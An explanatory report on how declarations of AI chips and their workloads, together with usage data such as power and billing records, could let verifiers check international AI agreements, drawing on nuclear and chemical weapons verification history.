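# Declarations of AI Chips and Workloads: How They Help Verification, and Why Usage Data Alone Cannot Classify Workloads

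## What is declared, and what usage data records

Several proposals for agreements on AI would have states and companies declare the specialised chips they hold and the work those chips do. Such a declaration is a formal statement that another party, the verifier, can check. The declaring party may be a state, a company or a data centre operator, and the verifier may be another state, an international agency or a third party. Computing hardware is relatively easy to track. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that electricity has many other uses, and that algorithms and stored data take up so little physical space that accounting for them would probably be more intrusive.

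Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips and is in a country that has agreed not to train models above a certain size. Its operator declares that the chips serve a chatbot to paying customers. An outsider could ask what the chips are running, or whether they are running the declared work.

Without a declaration, a verifier has to work out what a chip is running from measurements alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes the default method. One country runs many kinds of work on its own chips, labels the resulting measurements and uses them to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new measurements into the same categories. The country then applies the classifier to another country's chips, which may have a different design and run different models. When the operator declares the work, the verifier has to detect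 a departure from the declaration, and can do so without knowing what the departure is. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests this approach on a single chip. The verifier does not trust the operator's statement of what the chip runs, and uses measurements to check whether anything else is running.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) is a quantitative analysis of whether the amount of computation an operator declares is consistent with a power reading from a trusted meter. A power meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared computation took place, so that is an assumption of the analysis. A verifier of the invented data centre would need to know both that the chatbot ran and that nothing else ran beside it.

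### Chips, clusters and workloads

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a computer chip that performs AI calculations efficiently. It sits on a circuit board with its own memory, and a server holds several of these boards. A cluster is a group of linked servers that can work together on one task. A data centre is the facility that houses one or more clusters, along with their power supply and cooling. A large training run needs good connections as well as many chips, because the chips must exchange data constantly. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a cloud customer who asks for tens of thousands of chips on one fast network is much more likely than other customers to be planning large-scale training.

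A workload is a program or job that runs on a cluster. The workloads of most interest here involve large language models, which consist of billions of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights. The chips run a batch of text forward through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, run a backward pass to work out how each weight contributed to the error, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat with the next batch. Inference uses the model without changing its weights. The chips process the user's prompt (prefill) and then generate the answer one token at a time (decode). A token is a word or part of a word.

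AI chips also run other workloads. Developers fine-tune finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of data, and researchers try out new designs in short experiments. Some AI chips are used for scientific simulation or graphics.

### Declarations of hardware and declarations of use

A declaration of hardware covers who owns which chips and where they are. For the invented data centre, it could be a registry listing each chip's owner, address, model and serial number. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketches a hypothetical agreement in which states would tell an international organisation the location, capabilities and identifier of each cutting-edge AI chip on their territory, and would report chip-making machines in the same way. Baker and colleagues think a chip-by-chip registry makes checking easier but is not strictly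 necessary, since an owner could declare whole clusters.

A declaration of use states which models, code and data the chips work with and how much computation they perform. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes such a declaration among its options for verification. The operator of a declared cluster would state the workloads and operations of its chips. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, a use declaration contains model weights, training code, training data and the data that pass through the model when people use it, along with whatever else the checks require, such as intermediate results and figures on how busy the hardware was.

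That content makes declarations of use far more sensitive. Weights and algorithms are an AI company's core property, and anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. The data may also include customers' private conversations with the chatbot. A list of data centres is much less useful to a rival. An adversary could in principle use it to pick military targets, but Baker and colleagues observe that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

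Use declarations reveal more when they are more detailed, and some contain very little detail. In Kimpson's experiment, the only declared activities are generating tokens, reading prompts and standing idle. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could ask large customers for the intended purpose of the hardware, or for the nature of any sufficiently large workload. Such brief declarations reveal almost nothing about how a model works, but they also support fewer checks, because a verifier who knows only that a workload is "inference" cannot repeat the calculation. Baker and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off with technology that lets a verifier run agreed tests on a full declaration and learn only a little, such as whether it passed. One candidate is Confidential Computing, a set of hardware features that keeps data encrypted except inside an approved program. Baker and colleagues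 see reasons to expect that current versions can be hacked, so for now a party that makes a detailed use declaration still risks exposing the information in it.

### Usage data

Between a thin declaration and full access to code lies a large body of measurements that many operators already collect in order to send bills and keep machines healthy. Usage data here means measurements of how hardware is used, without the code, the data or the model. The main kinds are these:

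| Usage data | What it records | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Type and number of chips a customer rents, and for how many hours | The cloud company's accounts |
| Power | Electricity that a chip, a server or a whole site draws | The chip's own sensor, a probe on a supply cable, or a meter at the site's input |
| Temperature and clock speeds | How hot the chip is and how fast its circuits tick | Counters built into the chip |
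| Utilisation | How busy the chip's computing units are | Counters built into the chip |
| Memory | How much memory is in use, and how fast data moves in and out of it | Counters built into the chip |
| Network traffic | Volume, timing and destination of data between chips, between servers, and in or out of the site | Network equipment and counters |

The volume and timing of network traffic are usage data, but its contents are not. A device that copied the traffic itself could capture pieces of the model and its code, and Baker and colleagues treat such "network taps" as a much more powerful form of inspection. Code, training data and settings such as the learning rate are clearly not usage data. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies typically cannot inspect or retain them, by design.

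Even billing records, the least detailed entry in the table, can be used to put an upper limit on how much computation a customer could have done. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy around 60,000 H100s for 90 days if the chips achieved 34% of their peak speed. (A 2023 US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report runs above that size.) At the same speed, the 10,000 chips in the invented data centre would need 540 days. A customer who rented them for two months could not have finished such a run there, whatever program they ran, but could have completed part of one spread across several providers.

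The other measurements vary widely in how much detail they record. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine values from each chip once a second: utilisation of the chip and of its memory, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing each way between the chip and the rest of the server. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of a single chip and recorded its current about 200,000 times a second. The coarsest measurement is a single meter for the whole site, which Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulate in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. It records only the combined power of the main workload, smaller jobs and the facility's constant overhead.

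Coarse measurements are easier to trust because a verifier can take them with its own meter, attached to an input cable and secured against tampering. This is the main reason Kimpson and colleagues give for working with such a coarse signal. The nine readings come from hardware and software that the operator controls, so Rahman and Tajdari have to assume that some protection in the chip stops a dishonest owner from altering the values or switching them off. That assumption is easier to accept when a cloud company monitors a customer, who controls only the rented software.

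### What training costs, and what it looks like from outside

All attempts to tell training from inference by usage data rely on the two being physically different work. In an ordinary language model with N weights, a forward pass takes roughly 2N floating-point operations (FLOP) per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because at every layer the chips have to calculate how the error depends on the weights and on the layer's inputs, and each calculation is about as large as the forward one. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP per token, while training needs both and takes about 6N. For a model with 100 billion weights, that is 200 billion operations per token in inference and 600 billion in training. These figures are approximate and leave out some smaller operations. Rahman and Tajdari regard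 the backward pass as a physical constraint on anyone who tries to hide training, since the extra operations consume energy however the software is disguised.

A meter would not show three times the power during training, because the ratio is per token and an outsider does not see tokens. An equally busy chip performs about the same number of operations per second whether it is training or serving a model, but it processes fewer tokens when training. If the operator of the invented data centre declares the size of its model and the number of tokens served, a verifier can calculate how much computation that work requires and compare it with what the chips appear to have done.

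Without such a statement, a classifier has to rely on the patterns that the two kinds of work leave over time. Kimpson and colleagues describe the clearest one. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all draw a lot of power while calculating, then draw less while exchanging results before the next step. In the researchers' model, this cycle repeats roughly once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls regularly. Inference also proceeds in steps, but requests join and leave the batch at every step and new prompts arrive at random moments, which spreads the fluctuations over a broad range of frequencies. The evidence is synthetic. The training half of the model comes from an earlier study of how AI loads affect the electricity grid. The three researchers built the inference half themselves and had no measured traces from a large facility to compare it with. They also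 stress that a meter detects a periodic schedule rather than training itself, so it would also flag other work with a similar cycle.

### Correctness, completeness, legibility and false positives

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the agreement requires. Suppose the operator declares 10,000 chips at the invented site, and inspectors count 10,000. If the same company keeps another 3,000 chips in a warehouse across the country, the declaration is correct but incomplete, and counting chips at the first site would not reveal the others. A declaration of how chips are used can also be correct but incomplete. The operator might truthfully declare a chatbot that occupies 9,000 chips but not mention what the other 1,000 are doing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, checks declarations for both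 properties, and Baker and colleagues started from its framework when they divided AI verification into four subgoals. Completeness is generally harder to establish, because the verifier has to look for things the declaration doesn't mention.

Legibility is how easily an outsider can tell who holds which chips and what they are used for. It depends on hardware, rules and records together, and an agreement can increase it by means other than declarations. Baker's hypothetical treaty would confine the most capable chips to a few types of place, such as factories, data centres and storage sites, except for limited periods in transit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow limits on chips' operating speed or memory bandwidth, to make permitted inference easier to distinguish from prohibited training. Such measures make the invented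 data centre more legible, but honest operators lose some freedom in how they use their hardware.

The false-positive rate is the share of permitted work that a test wrongly flags. It doesn't measure how much forbidden work the test catches, so even a test that never flags anything has a perfect false-positive rate. Catching more forbidden work usually means wrongly flagging more permitted work, and the right balance depends on who is using the test. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to tolerate more false alarms than a cloud company, which would want to avoid accusing its customers.

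A false-positive rate that sounds low can still produce too many false alarms in a data centre. Kimpson's test checks the current in five-second windows, of which there are 17,280 a day. At a false-positive rate of 1%, one honest chip would produce about 173 flagged windows a day, and 10,000 honest chips about 1.7 million. Kimpson therefore raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows are flagged, and reports false alarms per hour separately. Heim and colleagues similarly warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting a cloud customer to a regulator. Any quoted rate therefore needs its unit, whether a window, a workload or a whole training run, and a description of the permitted work used to measure it.

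## How declarations divide the verification problem

Suppose an agreement forbids training a large model without prior approval, and the company behind the invented data centre does it anyway. The training has to run on chips, which the company has either declared or kept off its list. If it declared them, its account of what the chips do either omits the run or describes it, truly or falsely. If the description is true, the company has openly reported a run it had no permission to carry out.

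There are no other possibilities. Baker and colleagues attach a subgoal to each of the four, which is a claim that the verifier has to confirm:

| Subgoal | Claim to confirm | Violation that would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A, accuracy | The company describes its declared workloads accurately | It reports a chatbot on chips that are training a new model |
| 1.B, compliance | The accurately described workloads follow the rules | It truthfully reports a training run that has no approval |
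| 2.A, undeclared use | Declared clusters do no other large-scale work | It reports a chatbot on 6,000 chips and trains on the other 4,000 |
| 2.B, undeclared clusters | No other large-scale clusters exist | It trains on chips in a warehouse that is not on its list |

If all four claims are true, the forbidden run cannot have happened, because there is nowhere it could have run. Baker and colleagues call this property deductive validity. Correctness and completeness alone do not provide it, because a correct and complete declaration can still describe forbidden work, so compliance needs its own subgoal. Splitting completeness into undeclared use and undeclared clusters is more a matter of convenience. If there were five ways to detect each, analysts would have to assess 25 pairs of methods under a combined subgoal, but only ten methods under separate ones.

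The deduction applies only to large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as an amount of computation that takes thousands of high-end chips several months. No verifier will be certain of all four claims, and doubt about any one of them makes the conclusion less certain.

The division also affects where a verifier looks for witnesses. The engineers who do the forbidden work and the officials who order it would know about any of these violations. A hidden cluster also involves many other kinds of people. Baker and colleagues list construction and maintenance staff, finance departments, and suppliers of chips and energy.

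Some rules need fewer checks. To verify a cap on how many chips a company owns, Baker and colleagues would ask only for declarations of ownership and then look for undeclared clusters, because the cap does not depend on what the chips do. A rule that a provider must run the model it advertises, not a cheaper one, needs only the accuracy check. For a ban on certain kinds of training, a verifier could set aside the chips shown to be doing something else and examine the rest. Sorting workloads into training and inference would help verify such a ban, but Baker and colleagues consider that distinction too coarse for most other rules, especially as developers may increasingly use inference to generate training data.

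Researchers can also use the framework to identify which parts of the problem a method covers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash, a short code that identifies a piece of data without revealing it, for everything that passes. An auditor can later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checks. The method addresses accuracy and undeclared use, although it stops only the results of undeclared work from leaving the site, not the work itself. The paper does not address whether the declared work is permitted or whether other clusters exist.

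### The weakest subgoal

A party that wants to break the agreement has to evade only one of the four checks, and will presumably choose the easiest. Suppose a verifier would detect a false description with probability 0.9, a truthful report of forbidden work with probability 0.8, undeclared work on declared chips with probability 0.95, and a hidden cluster with probability 0.3. The party would then hide a cluster, and the chance of detection would be about 0.3. The average of the four probabilities, 0.74, would greatly overstate that chance. Raising the probability of detecting a hidden cluster to 0.6 would double the overall chance, but raising the probability of detecting a false description to 0.99 would not change it.

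Extra checks help when they address the same violation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a cheater has a 20% chance of getting past one mechanism and a 5% chance of getting past a second, independent one, and so a 1% chance of getting past both. In the example above, adding a second way of finding hidden clusters that works half the time would cut the company's chance of escaping to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and raise detection from 0.3 to 0.65. This calculation requires the two methods to be independent. If both rely on the same satellite images, a roof that hides the cluster might defeat both.

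The weakest-link rule is an approximation because it assumes that the cheater knows the odds of detection and cares about nothing else. A secret data centre also takes money, power and builders, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements could push a cheater towards a riskier option. The cheater might instead misdescribe work at a site it already owns, despite a 90% chance of detection, or give up the plan.

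The rule also does not account for small violations that add up. Suppose the forbidden run needs 4,000 chips, and the verifier reliably notices undeclared work or an undeclared cluster only when it involves at least 3,000. The company could use 2,000 chips at the declared site and 2,000 in the warehouse. Whether this lowers the company's risk of being caught depends on the chance of detecting each half and on whether the two detections are correlated. If the verifier has an independent 10% chance of finding each half, it has a 19% chance of finding at least one, which is lower than the 30% chance of finding a single hidden cluster. If the chance is 20% for each half, the chance of finding at least one rises to 36%.

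Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer. If the agreement concerns activities above a certain size, the verifier could look for both declared and undeclared violations at half that size, so that two violations just below the halved threshold could not add up to a forbidden one. Splitting each category again would require halving the threshold again. With a lower threshold, the verifier has to watch smaller clusters, and there are many more of them.

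### Negative claims

Detection of hidden clusters got the lowest number in the example because it is harder to prove that something doesn't exist than that it does. Harack and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but no single demonstration proves that it lacks one. A credible account of what one research team does leaves open whether another team exists elsewhere. A state can also show its laws, and even its prosecutions under them, without showing that it isn't secretly working against them.

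Computation is a severe case of this problem because so little of it is visible. In a blog post about the work of Harack and colleagues, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Drawing on earlier work on cloud providers by Heim and colleagues, Harack and colleagues consider it very difficult to classify workloads reliably even from detailed hardware usage data, and even when nobody is hiding anything. They see this as one reason to organise agreements around declarations.

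A declaration turns part of a negative claim into a list of positive ones. To show that no chip at a site is training a forbidden model, the operator can state what each chip does and support each statement with evidence. The verifier can then check a sample of these statements. Cankaya and colleagues give the formula for a random sample of hashed records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, whether the site produces a million records or a trillion. This assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. The verifier cannot sample undeclared sites this way, because it has no list to draw from.

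Harack and colleagues point out that the finite supply of computing power also limits the problem. Suppose a verifier knows from sales records that a country has bought 100,000 AI chips and has confirmed what 96,000 of them are doing. Undeclared work can then use at most 4,000 of the chips the country bought. Each additional chip the verifier accounts for shrinks the remainder, so declarations by honest operators make it harder for others in the same country to hide undeclared work.

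The calculation depends on an accurate total, and a country that secretly makes chips could have far more than 100,000. Harack and colleagues concede this, but add that the money and skilled people a country puts into its known chip production are not available for secret production, so a verifier could still roughly estimate how large the error might be. It is also uncertain how firmly a verifier can account for the known chips. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, power measurements alone could in the worst case leave room for hidden computation equal to 1.16 times a machine's declared capacity. This falls to 0.059 times under the most favourable assumptions, which include the verifier's ability to re-run the declared work.

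### Agreements that are easier to check

Harack and colleagues describe three kinds of provision that negotiators can put in an agreement to make verification easier. An agreement can ban conduct that obstructs verification, as the START treaty did when it required the parties to broadcast missile-test data unencrypted. It can permit ways of gathering information that would otherwise be illegal, such as the reconnaissance flights under the Open Skies Treaty. It can also require declarations, so that a verifier only has to find something that contradicts a state's declaration.

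A state could obstruct verification by submitting more declarations, or more complicated ones, than the verifier can process. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement limit the number of declarations, their complexity, or both. Such limits matter most for the parts of a verification system that are hard to expand, such as inspectors and computing facilities that both sides trust.

Declarations do not always have to be detailed or immediately readable. For a rule that only approved models may serve users, Harack and colleagues think it might be enough to declare a model's digital fingerprint and the identifiers of the hardware that runs it. For sensitive facts, such as where a military keeps its chips, a state could use cryptographic escrow: it would hand over a code that fixes the contents of its declaration without disclosing them, then reveal parts later, on a schedule or when challenged.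 If it changed an entry in the meantime, the code would no longer match. However, a state could still lie in the original declaration, and the delay would give it time to benefit from the lie. Harack and colleagues therefore want some parts revealed early, ideally chosen at random or by the other side.

### What a false declaration is worth

One objection to declarations is that a party willing to break an agreement will also be willing to lie about it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that self-reporting by developers does not replace external oversight and verification. A declaration that nobody can check is weak evidence, because honest and dishonest parties would write much the same thing.

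Even so, a false declaration commits the party to specific claims that other evidence can contradict. If a satellite photographs a large data centre that is missing from a country's declaration, the verifier can tell that something is wrong without knowing what runs inside. Without a duty to declare, the photograph would show only that the building exists. Employees can also contradict a false declaration. Baker and colleagues describe a procedure in which employees read the parts of a declaration that concern their own work, under joint supervision and on a screen that neither side's supervisor can see. An engineer who knows that a cluster was used for training in the spring could then recognise that a declaration reporting it as a chatbot service is false.

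A duty to declare also creates a violation that is much easier to establish than a breach of the agreement's substantive rules. An agreement can treat refusal to cooperate with a check as a procedural violation, and Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume it to indicate a substantive one. Reporting duties may also help assign blame. Baker and colleagues expect cloud providers and host governments to notice violations on their own hardware or territory sooner than an international verifier would. A government that reports a company's violation is less likely to be behind it, while one that fails to report it despite a duty to do so may be complicit.

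The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that supply computing power would check for this declaration before granting access to a large cluster, so a developer who skipped it could not get the chips from a provider that followed the scheme. The scheme does little about developers with their own data centres.

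Finally, a declaration gives the verifier specific claims to ask about. Many discrepancies will have innocent explanations, such as a broken meter or a clerical error. Baker and colleagues set out responses that start with a request for clarification. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier can investigate the site more closely, for instance by inspecting more of its chips, and then ask to use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the party switch off its clusters during the investigation, at a high economic cost. The other parties could also impose partial penalties, so that no party benefits from repeated ambiguous violations.

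### Compliance, thresholds and badly chosen rules

An accurate declaration can still describe forbidden work. A company might openly declare its training data and hope that nobody notices the prohibited biological sequences in it. Catching this requires a test for whatever the rule forbids, but Baker and colleagues regard existing evaluations of both risks and safeguards as limited. Harack (2026) warns in *AI Verification* that a party who knows the detailed contents of a test can pass it while defeating its purpose. He proposes computing methods that keep the test secret from the party and the party's data secret from the verifier.

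Thresholds leave a different gap, because some dangerous work may need few chips. Baker and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether a frontier model must be deployed at scale to be dangerous. They exclude smaller uses partly because of what monitoring them would require. A hundred high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 H100 chips, so an agreement covering tens of AI chips would have to rule out secret collections of consumer hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Puri's findings that models well below governance thresholds can pose significant safety risks, and that lowering thresholds to block attacks with such models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

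Developers might also keep a large project below a threshold by splitting it into pieces. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must cover small sites too. They argue that if a developer split one run into a thousand small jobs, random tests of small jobs would be enough to catch the attempt. This works only for jobs on clusters that the verifier can see.

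An agreement can also require declarations from organisations, which may suit research that needs little computation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that organisations with a significant risk of conducting forbidden research identify themselves and accept monitoring. An AI system would screen all their code for signs of such research, and some organisations would also have full-time auditors on their premises. As with chips, inspectors would have to confirm that the screening covered all the code, and would need a separate way to deal with organisations that failed to come forward.

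A rule can also fail to prevent the harm it was written to address. An agreement might limit the number of operations used in training because its parties fear dangerous capabilities, but a developer might reach those capabilities with fewer operations. A verifier who confirmed all four subgoals would then establish only that nobody broke the rule. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rules as a separate, unsolved problem. They also expect violations to become easier as manufacturers produce more and better chips and developers find more efficient algorithms, so they doubt that verifiers could enforce a fixed limit on computation indefinitely. They think verification can oversee the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do.

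### Where the probabilities come from

The numbers in the weakest-link example were invented. The real chance that a verifier would notice a false claim depends on equipment and on opponents, so it cannot be derived from the logical argument that the four claims together imply compliance. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around their chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. Among the experts behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, optimists estimate that hardware-based verification between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic consider it impossible.

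Evidence about hidden clusters is thin as well. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents as one that outsiders could detect, but acknowledges that the figure comes from a single analysis. That analysis shows that detection is possible at that size, but not how small a facility would have to be to escape notice. The paper also lists active concealment as a subject that needs more research. One proposed hiding place is the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or visual surveillance would reveal a cluster there, a question that, according to the paper, nobody had seriously investigated before.

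## What nuclear and chemical declarations achieved

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, almost every state without nuclear weapons has promised never to make them. These states may still run reactors, but the materials and equipment used for nuclear power could also be used to make weapons. The treaty therefore requires these states to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), known as safeguards.

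### How nuclear safeguards work

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state reports all its nuclear material and the material's locations to the IAEA. Inspectors then check whether the report is correct. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes, they count and weigh containers, measure radiation, take samples for laboratory analysis and compare buildings with their declared layouts. Between visits, they rely on cameras and automatic measuring equipment.

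Inspectors use different measurements to catch different kinds of cheating. A state might empty a few containers, so inspectors check many of them quickly and roughly. It might instead take a little from each of many containers, so inspectors also measure a random sample precisely. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion. If a state had tampered with one container in twenty in a large store, a random sample of 45 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of those containers, and a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance.

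Those targets apply to a "significant quantity", the IAEA's estimate of how much material a state needs for one weapon. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. Critics think a weapon could take between an eighth and a half of the official amounts. If they are right, a state could divert enough for a bomb without reaching the threshold.

Material also moves between sites, so a dishonest operator could claim that a missing container had just left. At some facilities, operators must therefore record certain deliveries on arrival and hold the material for a set time, during which inspectors may visit at random. When the figures don't match, the IAEA normally first asks the state to explain, and may then repeat the measurements or request wider access. All this takes a lot of work: in 2014, safeguards covered some 1,300 facilities and other locations, and involved more than 2,700 inspections and design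 checks and almost a million accounting entries in states' reports (IAEA, 2015).

These procedures mostly check whether what a state has declared is correct. Checking whether it has left anything out is a separate problem, which the IAEA faced in two countries at almost the same time.

### North Korea's initial report

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It submitted its initial report on 4 May, and inspections began that month. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives the agency's account of what followed.

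At its nuclear centre in Nyongbyon, North Korea had a small reactor and a nearly complete reprocessing plant, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Reprocessing dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium from the radioactive waste. North Korea said it had run only one reprocessing campaign there, in 1990, with fuel from the reactor. It showed inspectors some plutonium and waste solutions, and declared that both came from that campaign.

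Inspectors could test this account in two ways. First, they could compare the plutonium with the history that North Korea gave for the fuel. Plutonium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the element that differ in weight, and their proportions depend on how long the fuel spent in the reactor. Second, they could check whether the plutonium and the waste matched each other, since both supposedly came from the same fuel. By July 1992 inspectors had begun to find that the plutonium matched neither the fuel's stated history nor the waste. The IAEA later explained that the composition of the waste indicated undeclared plutonium, and the composition of the plutonium indicated waste that inspectors had not seen.

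Inspectors found the discrepancy because North Korea's declaration was specific. If it had declared only a weight of plutonium, inspectors could have confirmed the weight and learned little else. But it also named the fuel and a single campaign, and laboratory analysis could contradict those claims. Inspectors could therefore tell that the account was false or incomplete without finding the missing plutonium. They could not tell whether the missing amount was grams, which would have had little military value, or kilograms.

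To find out, the IAEA asked for more operating records and for access to two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. Officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building also had a level below ground. North Korea refused a second visit, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. The IAEA replied that its own samples had cast doubt on whether the initial report was complete, and that it could not ignore what it knew about the sites.

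In February 1993 the Director General requested access under a clause that allows special inspections when a state's information is inadequate. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. This formal finding came less than eleven months after the initial report. According to Baker, the United States provided the tip-offs about the sites, so the declaration wasn't the only source of evidence. But the declaration gave the IAEA its own grounds for acting on foreign intelligence, which North Korea could otherwise have dismissed as hostile.

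None of this stopped North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and diplomacy also failed. According to a September 2022 IAEA report quoted in Hiroshima for Peace, the agency had had no access to any location in the country since April 2009.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq also had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. Meanwhile, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to those facilities and came close to making a bomb. Outsiders discovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

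The checks on declared material may well have worked as their designers intended. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards. Iraq planned to do so after it invaded Kuwait, but gave up when bombing destroyed equipment it needed. Iran, Libya and Syria also pursued weapons through secret facilities while under comprehensive agreements, and the safeguards did not reveal this. A cheater looking for the least guarded route would do the same, although states also have other reasons to keep a weapons programme away from foreign visitors.

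Experts suggest that the negotiators left this gap because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought most states could not build a full set of fuel facilities alone. The negotiators may also have considered far-reaching inspections politically impossible and lacked a good way to detect hidden sites. Baker cautions that these experts usually offer little evidence, but the expectation about intelligence agencies clearly proved wrong in Iraq.

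According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the IAEA's governing bodies reaffirmed between 1991 and 1993 that existing agreements gave the agency the right and the duty to verify completeness as well as correctness. The agency began to use powers it already had, such as testing environmental samples for traces of nuclear material. But it also needed the means to verify completeness, and a text published by the Acronym Institute describes the tools under the basic agreement as limited. A programme of reform followed, and in May 1997, according to the IAEA, the board approved a model for an Additional Protocol that states could sign in addition to their existing agreements.

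The Additional Protocol also requires states to declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and non-nuclear buildings on the same site as nuclear ones, where Iraq had hidden its work. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some restrictions, take environmental samples at other locations.

The longer list helps even when a state lies, because a centrifuge workshop missing from it is as hard to explain as a data centre missing from an AI declaration. But inspectors first have to learn that the workshop exists. Baker identifies four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Intelligence tips wholly or mainly prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq the Security Council had given the agency exceptional powers after the Gulf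 War. Even with the Additional Protocol, the IAEA often cannot settle for years whether a state's declarations are complete. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol in force.

### Missile counts under START

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their nuclear missiles in the SALT I agreements of 1972, which included no inspections because the Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy. Each side monitored the other with satellites and similar equipment. The 1987 INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, introduced inspections, and START I in 1991 and New START in 2010 continued them.

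Under these three treaties, each side told the other where all its treaty-limited missiles and other delivery vehicles were, and updated the list as it moved or destroyed them. Inspectors visited declared bases between 10 and 28 times a year, depending on the treaty, and mostly counted items or measured their length. Soft covers over the front ends of missiles let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design. Each government relied on its own satellites and spies, rather than these inspections, to search for secret bases.

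Some checks were continuous. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a blog post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. New START's negotiators dropped continuous monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

Only one government accusation of secret and serious cheating arose under the three treaties. The United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile, about five years after the work began. Baker tentatively considers American monitoring adequate, because Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. Neither side is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than it was allowed, so nobody knows how well the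 system would have detected a large hidden arsenal. A working data exchange did not keep Russia from suspending its participation in New START during its invasion of Ukraine.

### Syria's chemical weapons declaration

The Chemical Weapons Convention has to cover civilian industry as well as arsenals. Member states declare any chemical weapons they hold and any plants that make or use certain listed chemicals for peaceful purposes, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects both. For some substances, the intended use decides whether they count as weapons. When the OPCW's council demanded in 2020 that Syria declare its remaining chemical weapons, the demand covered chlorine, but only chlorine that Syria did not intend for permitted purposes.

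Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The website Al-Bab (2025) reports that Syria's first declaration listed 41 facilities at 23 sites. Syria also declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. All the declared chemicals left the country in 2014, and the OPCW has since verified that they and all 27 declared production facilities were destroyed. The OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria had declared, but some people on social media took this to mean that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

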